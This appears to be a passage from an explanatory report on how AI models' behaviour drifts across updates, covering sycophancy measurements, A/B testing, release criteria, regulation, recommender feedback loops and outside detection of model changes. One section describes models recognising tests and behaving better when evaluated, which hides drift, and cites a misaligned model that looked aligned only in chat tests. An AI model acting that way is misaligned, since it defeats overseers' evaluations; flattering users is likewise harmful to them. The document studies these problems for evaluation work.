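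Moving the instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question made one small Qwen model give in to the objection 19 points more often and another 8 points less often on the same 36 questions. A developer should therefore keep the prompt wording fixed between versions. Even then, two versions may react differently to the same instruction, so a change that appears under only one wording is weak evidence of a changed disposition.

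### Sycophancy and warranted changes of mind

A model can score well on many of these tests by never changing its answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures two kinds of change separately. "Unsupported yielding" is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user objects without giving a reason. "Rational updating" is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after seeing good evidence.

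The researchers trained four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure and tested each on four datasets. Unsupported yielding fell on every dataset for three of the models but rose on all four for Qwen3-8B. In nine of the 12 cases where it fell, the model also became less willing to accept evidence in at least one of two formats. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsupported yielding fell by 33 points, but its rate of rational updating fell by about 50. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence helped, but did not always remove the conflict between the two goals.

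Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models questions with a claim that contradicted their initial answer. When the claim came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When it came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the claims were correct, so some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy was a failure to learn from correct claims. Within a single model, system prompts against sycophancy also reduced adoption of claims from both the user and the reliable source, although the prompts mentioned only the user.

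Reducing sycophancy can also make a model colder. When Pulipaka and colleagues told eight models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1% of scenarios, but its rate of failing to respond properly to users' feelings and circumstances rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. None of the models failed the rule about accepting new evidence, with or without the instruction, which suggests that reducing sycophancy does not inevitably make a model stubborn. A prompt that also asked for warmth reduced sycophancy by about half or more in four models without making them colder, but the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

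A release test should therefore include users who are wrong, users who are right and users who bring new evidence. In the Great Wall example, the assistant should keep its answer if the parent simply insists that the wall is visible from the Moon. It should change its answer if it has the wall's length wrong and the parent quotes a reliable survey. A candidate that changes its answer less often in both situations may be more stubborn rather than more honest.

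### Models that recognise tests

All of these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it does with users. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were tests. Given one test transcript and one real conversation, the models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study were each better at this than their predecessors. The study measured how well models can recognise tests when asked, but not whether they act on that recognition.

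If a model does act on it, the drift disappears from the measurements. Suppose the version from round 5 accepts 19.1% of false premises in ordinary use, but only 5%, like the original, when it suspects a test. If it recognises a share $s$ of the test prompts, the measured rise is

$$(1-s)\times 14.1 \text{ points}$$

At $s=0.9$ this is 1.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise with 400 prompts. At $s=1$ it is zero, so adding prompts would not reveal a difference. A better judge would not reveal one either, because the answers being scored really are good, nor would a comparison with an older ancestor, because the answers match the ancestor's too.

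Further training can hide a trait from the usual tests without any deliberate deception by the model, as it did in Dubiński and colleagues' models. Kaplan cites a similar experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, averaging 6 out of 7 on a rating of this resemblance, but the most test-like ones did not show less drift than the others. Kaplan also cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But an outside evaluator once declined to give an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

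Prompts drawn unpredictably from real use are harder for a model to recognise as tests, and its activations may reveal a change that its answers do not. Kaplan considers these the available defences but did not test them against a model that hides its drift. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers found activation directions linked to test recognition and changed the models' safety-related behaviour by suppressing or amplifying them. A developer could suppress these directions in both the candidate and the ancestor and repeat the comparison, although this might also change other behaviour.

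## Deciding whether to release after live user tests

A candidate that passes the developer's own tests usually goes to a small share of real users before everyone gets it. In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users the candidate and leaves the others on the current version. Each user keeps the same version during the test, so a difference between the groups comes from the version or from chance. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answer users prefer when shown two side by side, and patterns of use. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI does not say how many people were in the test or how long it ran.

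These counts are hard to interpret. Only users who bother to click leave ratings, and a side-by-side choice concerns a single answer. Counts of return visits cover all users, but someone may come back because an earlier answer worked, because it failed, or because they were lonely.

Live tests are also far more sensitive than most tests of dispositions. Suppose 100,000 people use each version and about half of them return the next day. A difference of 0.44 percentage points in the return rate would be statistically significant, whereas the earlier test of false agreement, which used 400 prompts, needed a difference of at least 3.2 points. A team can therefore be confident that users like a candidate slightly more while having only a vague idea whether it has become less honest.

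### What a short test misses

Google's search advertising team had this problem with ads. Showing more of them brings in more money within days, but over months users learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, tracked users' willingness to click after ten changes to the system. In each case it moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. An effect of this kind after $t$ days is

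$$\text{effect}(t) = s + (l - s)\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where $s$ is the immediate effect, $l$ the long-run effect, and $\tau$ sets how slowly users adapt. Suppose an update to an assistant at first raises the share of users who return each day by 2 points but eventually lowers it by 4, with $\tau$ at 30 days. A one-week test would measure an average gain of about 1.4 points, and the developer would release the update. The effect turns negative after 12 days, and a 90-day test would measure an average loss of 2.1 points.

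Running the test for longer isn't enough, because seasons and other product changes also alter the difference between the two versions, often by more than the slow effect does. Hohnhold and colleagues found that they could not correct for this with statistical models, so after the test they gave both groups the same version. Any difference that remained had to come from how the earlier months had changed the users.

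That design produces a result only at the end of the study. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers also gave the new version to a fresh random group each day, for that day only, and compared this group with people who had used the new version all along. Both groups saw the same product, so the difference between them came from long exposure. The studies typically lasted about three months. Partly because of these studies, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, which was good for both users and revenue.

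A chatbot company could use both designs, with some complications. An assistant with memory would still have facts from the old conversations after both groups moved to the same model, and a user whose assistant changed personality for one day would probably notice.

Google's users eventually clicked less, so the damage appeared in a number the company already tracked. But flattered users may come back more often, so a longer test of return visits would only make the flattering version look better. The developer would have to measure something else, such as whether users still believe a false claim a month later.

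### Trials of sycophantic assistants

Several experiments have measured both how users rate an assistant and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Compared with people who used a less sycophantic assistant, they also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of using the assistant again 13% higher. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises a similar experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which short sycophantic conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated the sycophantic responses more highly.

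People also tend to choose a sycophantic assistant when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful.

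Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary assistant for comparison. They gave GPT-5.4-mini system prompts for three personas and left a fourth version without one. First they measured how often each ended up with the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four and rated it on five-point scales:

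| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with the objective persona | Satisfaction, compared with the objective persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No persona prompt | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users liked the most accurate assistant least, but they did not like the sycophantic ones any better than the ordinary one. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that existing models already give close to the amount of validation people enjoy. For a release decision, the similar ratings in the table for the sycophantic and ordinary assistants are as worrying as the lower rating for the most accurate one. A developer who releases any candidate that users like about as much as the current version would reject the objective persona and might accept the strongly sycophantic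 one.

With only about 50 people per persona, the experiment could have missed small differences. The prompts changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. In that case, a warmer but still accurate assistant could do well in an A/B test. Flattery also did no measurable damage in a second experiment, in which 198 people revised emails using the assistant's feedback. The final emails were of about the same quality for all four personas.

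### How far to trust users' preferences

Companies have good reasons to rely on users. Users bring tasks that no test set includes, and a small group of experts can mistake its own taste for quality. Users noticed the problem with GPT-4o within a weekend. Feeling understood is also a benefit, and a company needs a better reason to overrule people who want it than that its staff find the model annoying. Even Google's remedy relied on measuring users' behaviour, just at a later point.

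The case against relying on these tests is that users judge an answer before they know its consequences, and often cannot check it at all. The tests also leave out some of the people affected. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that an experiment that randomises users cannot measure effects on advertisers. Similarly, if a user decides not to make up with a friend after talking to an assistant, an A/B test won't measure the effect on the friend.

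User preferences are good evidence of whether an assistant is clear, quick and useful, but poor evidence of whether it agrees with users too much, because agreement raises the ratings.

### When metrics and testers disagree

Suppose that 5% of candidate models have a serious behavioural flaw, and that expert testers object to 60% of the flawed candidates and 10% of the sound ones. An objection then raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 24%. A good A/B result should reassure the developer only if flawed candidates do well in A/B tests less often than sound ones. If both do well equally often, the chance stays at 24%. If the flaw is flattery, and flattering candidates do well 80% of the time compared with 50% for sound ones, a good result raises the chance to 34%.

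The numbers are invented, but they show why it was wrong to release HH because users had liked it, and why testers should not have an automatic veto. With these numbers, about three in four of the candidates that testers object to would be sound. A sensible response to an objection is to delay the release and write a test for what the testers describe.

A *blocking criterion* is a limit that no gain elsewhere can offset. The developer should set it before seeing the A/B results, so that nobody has a popular candidate to defend yet. It should apply to the total rise since the last full review, because a limit on each release can miss a gradual increase. In the earlier series, where false agreement rises from 5% to 19.1% in five rounds, a limit of 5 points per release would never block anything, because the largest step is 4.2 points. The same limit on the total would block round 3, at 6.5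 points. If the team uses 400 prompts and requires the upper end of the margin of error to stay below 5 points, the limit on the total would block round 2. The full review then has to judge whether the total is acceptable, because otherwise each review would permit another 5 points.

Long-term holdout groups apply the same idea to live users. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps some users out of all the changes to measure their combined effect. A chatbot company could keep a random group of users on the same earlier model for a year. This is expensive, and those users would miss improvements, including safety fixes. As in any long test of flattery, the company also needs to measure more than how much people use the chatbot.

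Opt-in trials are cheaper. Volunteers know they are trying a new version and can describe what feels wrong, which can't be learned from a count of return visits. But they are probably more experienced and more critical than most users, so their ratings are weak evidence of how everyone else would react.

### What OpenAI promised

Before April 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. On 2 May 2025 it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence comes from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B results look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases. It also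 promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

On paper, these promises make sycophancy a release criterion, but OpenAI did not say what score would stop a launch or which older version a candidate has to match. In its first post, on 29 April, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help with flattery only if users tire of it.

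OpenAI's later account of the goblins suggests that the company released GPT-5.5 even though employees had noticed the habit before the launch. Holding back a release over a harmless habit would have been excessive, so this is weak evidence about how the company would treat flattery.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal obligations, has risk tiers for cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, but none for sycophancy. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but a model that agrees too readily is not necessarily manipulating anyone.

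Other developers' published practice covers different parts of the problem. Cursor's A/B test of Composer measured how many of the model's edits stayed in users' code, which is closer to a real outcome than a thumbs-up. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular reports that include tests of alignment as well as capability, and it includes plans for systematic assessments of Claude's behavioural tendencies. But the policy is about catastrophic risk and sets no limit on everyday flattery.

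### When small updates require a new assessment

A developer may also have to reassess a model under a law, a code it has signed or its own policy. These rules have different criteria for whether a model has changed enough to need reassessment.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI go through the full risk process before releasing a new model with systemic risks and before significantly updating an existing one, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes lighter evaluations at trigger points in between. *The EU Code of Practice* explains a clause that reduces the work for a model similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe. If each update could serve as the comparison for the next, this clause would have the same weakness as testing each release only against its predecessor.

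The code addresses dispositions to some extent. One measure, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), requires signatories to describe how they intend the model to behave, including its principles, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. Reviewers can compare an update with this description. However, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the decision to release depends on whether the systemic risks are acceptable.

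California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that starts just below the threshold can cross it through updates. The Act does not add up changes in behaviour in a similar way.

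In these reports, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. It must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A growing disposition to evade control would therefore count, but sycophancy almost certainly would not, because its harm, however large in total, is spread over many separate conversations.

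The law firm Davis Polk says New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version copies California's trigger and definition of catastrophic risk. The act therefore treats dispositions the same way California's law does.

Anthropic once had a rule that directly addressed small updates. Its first policy, from 2023, required an evaluation every three months to check the effects of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months because it had found that the shorter one led to rushed testing. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated, or once its test results matched a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic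 used calendar time because it had no better measure of the improvements' combined effect. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, not to carry out an assessment at least that often.

A calendar rule requires a review even when nobody has noticed a change, but it sets the same interval regardless of how much the model has changed. If OpenAI had applied the rule to GPT-4o, starting with a full assessment of the August 2024 version, the six months would have ended in February 2025. The March version would then have needed a new assessment, but the April version, released 29 days later, would not. Cursor can release a checkpoint every five hours, so it could release more than 800 between assessments. Anthropic's rule was also meant to detect models that were "notably more capable". An update that made a model more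 flattering but no more capable could trigger an assessment under the calendar rule, but that assessment would test for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic replaced the rule in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, whether or not they have changed. These reports discuss what the models tend to do as well as what they can do. Between reports, a public release requires a separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed, so an update with the same capabilities and worse dispositions can wait for the next report. A model used inside the company requires a separate analysis if it significantly increases risk, including risk from misalignment, so a worse disposition can be enough.

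## What continuously retrained recommender systems show

Social networks and video apps were updating models from users' reactions long before chatbot companies existed. Their recommender systems rank posts, videos or ads to choose what each person sees, and what users click on or ignore becomes training data for the next version. If learning from users' reactions makes assistants worse over many small updates, recommenders are a good place to look for the same effect.

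ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a system called Monolith to make this loop faster. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages of training. In batch training, the model goes once through stored records of what users saw and did. In online training, which begins after deployment, the software turns each new click or like into a training example and adjusts the weights straight away. ByteDance copies the weights that represent single users and items to the live model about every minute, and the rest, which change more slowly, once a day.

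In a live test on an advertising model, online training beat batch training by 14–18% on each of seven days. The measure was AUC, which reflects how often a model scores an item the user clicked above one the user ignored. The ByteDance team attributes the gain to how quickly people's interests change. But what people click on next also depends on what the system has just shown them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) calls this a direct feedback loop and says it makes a model's behaviour hard to predict before release. It also says such loops are harder to notice when they work gradually, for example because the developer rarely updates the model.

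### A loop with two kinds of posts

Suppose half the posts in a feed are calm and half are angry, and users click on 10% of the calm posts they see and 12% of the angry ones. After each round, the developer sets each kind's share of the next feed equal to its share of the clicks. For every 100 posts shown in the first round, the angry ones get six clicks and the calm ones five, so the next feed is 54.5% angry. Angry posts then get more clicks partly because there are more of them, and every update multiplies the ratio of angry to calm posts by 1.2.

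The developer can prevent this by dividing the clicks on each kind of post by the number of times the system showed it. That correction is not enough if seeing angry posts makes people more likely to click on them. In the last row of the table, the click rate for angry posts rises each round by 2 percentage points times their share of the feed.

| What the system learns from | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Update 5 |
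|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | 50.0% | 54.5% | 59.0% | 63.3% | 67.5% | 71.3% |
| Clicks per showing | 50.0% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Clicks per showing, users' tastes change | 50.0% | 54.5% | 56.5% | 58.5% | 60.4% | 62.1% |

The rise to 54.5% comes from the target, because clicks favour anger slightly. Everything above that comes from the loop.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Some recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds without recommendations, and then ran for 50 more. Others trained after ten rounds and again in each of the next 90. The researchers measured how much each user's consumption overlapped with that of the user the system rated most similar. When the recommenders trained once,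 the overlap rose slightly above what perfect recommendations would produce, then returned to that level. When they trained repeatedly, the overlap kept growing, with no extra benefit to users.

Part of this contrast may come from the design. A recommender trained only once could suggest only items that existed at that point, and users consumed each item at most once, so it may have run out of good suggestions.

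In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model users whose interests change in response to recommendations. Clicking on an item makes the user a little more or less interested in it, depending on the item, and ignoring it has the opposite effect. They prove that interest in an item that keeps appearing drifts to an extreme under mild conditions, roughly that high interest tends to rise and low interest tends to fall. In their simulations, a recommender that knew users' interests exactly and always showed their favourites drove those interests to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn by trial and error. Random recommendations produced the slowest drift. A company that judged its system by accuracy could therefore mistake faster drift for progress. A steady supply of new items helped limit the drift, because the system could then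 show each item less often.

### Incentives to change the user

A system that has to predict clicks can do better by understanding its users or by making them more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied when training leads a system to change its users in this way. In one test, a learner could give up some reward now to get more at the next step, although its training counted only the current step. Ordinary training almost never produced this behavior. When the researchers trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, the behavior often spread, because learners that had given up reward one step earlier had more of it when the selection took place.

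The same kind of selection made a toy news recommender more accurate, and it also made the simulated readers' interests change faster and further. Moving learners between different copies of the environment solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The researchers designed the simulated readers to be changeable, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily real people's interests change.

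Choosing which model to release is also a selection step. Even if reinforcement learning scores one answer at a time, comparing how often users return to each candidate, as was done for the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, can favour a model that has made its users more dependent on it.

Training a recommender for long-term engagement directly creates an incentive to change users' tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a series of choices scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But judged by the users' initial tastes, the first recommender scored −0.08 and the second 1.99. The first had moved the simulated users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy.

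The researchers then also rewarded the long-term recommender for suiting users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, and the score based on users' original tastes rose to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulating users increases engagement, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

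### Changing anything changes everything

Some side effects of an update occur without a feedback loop. A model weighs its inputs against one another, so adding, removing or altering one changes how much the others count. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input has always been slightly too high, the model has learned to allow for that, so its predictions get worse when another team corrects the input without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues suggest using a frozen copy of the input until someone has tested the new version.

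For an assistant, the reward model is an input of this kind. If a developer has tuned the weights of several reward signals around an old reward model, replacing it with a more accurate one can upset the balance between the signals. Testing the new reward model on its own would not reveal this, just as separate tests of four signals missed their joint effect on false agreement in the earlier example.

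### Facebook's change of target

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would promote "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the change using internal documents. Posts earned one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being, but the company was also worried because people were commenting and posting less. Tests that August found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, although people spent less time on the site, as Facebook had predicted.

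Facebook's surveys that summer found many users thought their feeds had become worse. Publishers and political parties had also noticed what the formula rewarded. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Facebook's data scientists proposed giving less weight to the comments and reshares a post was likely to attract as it passed from person to person. This reduced false content in early tests on civic and health information, and Facebook adopted it for those topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other topics if that reduced engagement.

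Reducing harmful content did not always reduce engagement. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017. When the company finally cut the angry face's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

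Most of this evidence is internal memos and estimates by people who wanted more reach on Facebook. A company spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Still, the documents suggest that the harm came more from a badly chosen target than from a build-up through retraining. Facebook's staff set the weights, complaints came within months, and changing a single weight removed some of the harm without undoing years of training.

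The response of publishers and parties did grow. This resembles what Sculley and colleagues call a hidden feedback loop, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. The growing response could have made feeds angrier even if Facebook had never retrained its model.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an external audit of Twitter's feed. In February 2023, the researchers collected the top ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated these tweets in random order.

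The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the latest ones (0.06), but they wanted to see its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter had found in its own A/B tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A company that looked only at time spent would have missed users' dissatisfaction with the political tweets.

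Asking people what they want is only a partial remedy. When the researchers picked the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the user's political opponents disappeared. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A developer who replaced an assistant's thumbs-up clicks with a survey could have a similar problem, because people may also say they prefer answers that agree with them.

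The audit measured the feed at one point in time, so it can't show whether retraining had made the algorithm's choices angrier.

### Effects on what people believe

The evidence that feeds change people's attitudes is weaker. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on polarisation over up to three months. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a YouTube-like site. They created filter bubbles, in which people see mostly one side, and found little effect on polarisation. However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

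Users' own choices also affect what they see. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes a researcher whose study found that people who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do.

One large experiment did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' political opinions more conservative. The shifts were small, about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, one of the researchers told PsyPost, and switching had no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

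Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This may help explain the null results on Facebook and Instagram. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that those experiments could not show whether earlier exposure had already shaped people's views.

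None of these field studies compares a recommender that kept retraining with a frozen one that had the same target, so they can't show how much harm retraining adds. ByteDance's test of online against batch training came close to this comparison, but it lasted a week and the company published only the effect on accuracy.

### How far the comparison carries over to assistants

Like the developers of these feeds, assistant developers treat users' reactions as rewards, judge candidates partly by short-run measures such as return visits, and release many small updates. But four differences affect what assistant developers can learn from the comparison.

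A bad training target is more dangerous for an assistant than for a feed, because an assistant writes its own answers, whereas a recommender can show only what somebody has already made. Facebook's feed could show more angry posts only to the extent that people wrote them, and publishers needed time to learn what the formula rewarded. An assistant learns what users reward and starts producing more of it through the same training. It can also flatter users on any topic.

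Update schedules make assistants easier to test than recommender systems. Monolith updates its live model every minute, too often to test each version for changed dispositions. Developers update most assistants in separate rounds, so they can compare each candidate with a fixed earlier version before release. Cursor updates its coding model every five hours, which falls between the two.

Assistants also have written standards of behaviour. Facebook's point system rewarded posts for drawing comments, even furious ones. OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, already had a rule against sycophancy in April 2025. Such a rule can counter the influence of users' clicks if raters or judge models apply it during training, and testers can measure a model's behaviour against it. The rule offers little protection if it is used in neither training nor testing.

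Finally, assistants get much less feedback than recommenders. A recommender learns something from almost every item it shows, because ignoring an item is also a reaction, while users gave a heart to only about one in 1,000 Meta AI messages. Less feedback should slow the feedback loop, but the few people who give it may have unusual tastes.

Optimizing for users' reactions can make a product worse while the company's main measures improve. Of the findings from recommender systems, this one applies best to deployed AI models, and there is evidence for it from real users of Facebook and Twitter. The effect doesn't depend on repeated retraining, so updating a model in separate rounds doesn't protect against it. Facebook's feed got worse after one change of formula, which makes a single weighting mistake a more plausible explanation for the April 2025 update.

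The case for growth through retraining is weaker because it rests on simulations, but assistants can meet the conditions for it. If a developer fine-tunes each version on the previous version's answers that received a thumbs-up, flattering answers become more common with every round, as angry posts do when a recommender system learns from the number of clicks. Using a reward model that estimates how likely each answer is to get a thumbs-up avoids this if the starting checkpoint and reference model stay fixed, unless users come to expect more flattery. The small effects of feeds on political views suggest that users' expectations would change slowly, though people may get used to a friendly tone more easily than they give up a political opinion.

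A developer can prepare for this with little effort. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to record details of the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour. For an assistant, that means storing the model version with every thumbs-up and, ideally, how likely that version was to give the answer. The developer could then correct for how often each version flattered people and check whether users' taste for flattery had changed.

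## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

A developer can look up which version of a model wrote an answer, but users, auditors and most researchers can only send prompts and infer from the replies whether the model has changed. They can do this with a fixed set of prompts if they first measure how much the answers vary when the model hasn't changed.

### Comparing answers from two dates

The procedure has six steps:

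1. Fix the prompts and record everything sent with them: the model name, the route to it, the system prompt, the sampling and reasoning settings, and any tools.
2. Send the whole set twice on one day and count the outcomes that differ. An outcome is what the tester cares about, such as whether the model accepts a false premise, and not the exact wording.
3. Save the full answers.
4. Repeat both runs at a later date, along with a control that cannot have changed, such as an open-weight model on the tester's own computer.
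5. Have one judge grade the old and new answers together, without seeing the dates.
6. Compare the share of outcomes that changed between the dates with the share that changed within each date.

Suppose an auditor sends 200 prompts that contain false premises, and sends them again six weeks later:

| Runs compared | Outcomes that differ | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs on the first date | 12 | 6% |
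| Both runs on the second date | 16 | 8% |
| First run on each date | 38 | 19% |

Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model accepts premise $i$ on the first date, and $q_i$ the chance on the second. On average over many repetitions,

$$\text{share changed between dates} - \text{average share within dates} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

This difference is zero for an unchanged model, and here it is 19 − 7 = 12 points. The model may have reversed its behaviour on 12% of the prompts, or its chance of accepting the premise may have moved by about 35 points on all of them.

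The auditor also needs to know the direction of the changes. If 29 of the 38 changes went from correction to acceptance and 9 went the other way, false agreement rose by 10 points, with a margin of error of 5.9 points by the earlier formula for paired answers. With 19 changes each way, the average would not have changed, although just as many answers would have.

An auditor who repeats the test every week at the 95% level should expect two or three false alarms a year, so it's worth confirming a result on another day. Measuring noise on a single day, as in Kaplan's null test, can also underestimate the noise across weeks, and noise differs between models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) found that Claude models repeated 97.5–98.8% of their answers after two to four weeks, while a GPT model repeated only 85.6% after a few days.

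### Changes between named versions

The best-known outside comparison, now mostly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the researchers knew the models differed and wanted to find out how.

| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
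|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Medical exam, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that runs after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |

The clearest result is for GPT-3.5, because here the researchers also measured how much answers varied between runs of the same version. The model answered almost all of 1,506 opinion questions in both March and June, but 27% of its answers changed between the two months. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The change between months was therefore about 22 percentage points above the average variation within a version.

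Some of the other changes are weak evidence about ability. GPT-4's code got better between March and June, but the June version wrapped it in formatting marks that stopped it from running, which is a nuisance for anyone whose software runs the code directly.

The drop on prime numbers is also doubtful. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that the study at first tested only primes. It adds a test of 500 composite numbers without small factors, in which the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". It suggests that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed.

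The study's later version includes 500 randomly chosen composites, and the March model still scores 84.0% overall. But about two-thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from the last digit. A model that identified only those and called every other number prime would also score about 84%. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows why a test of changed ability needs hard examples of every possible answer.

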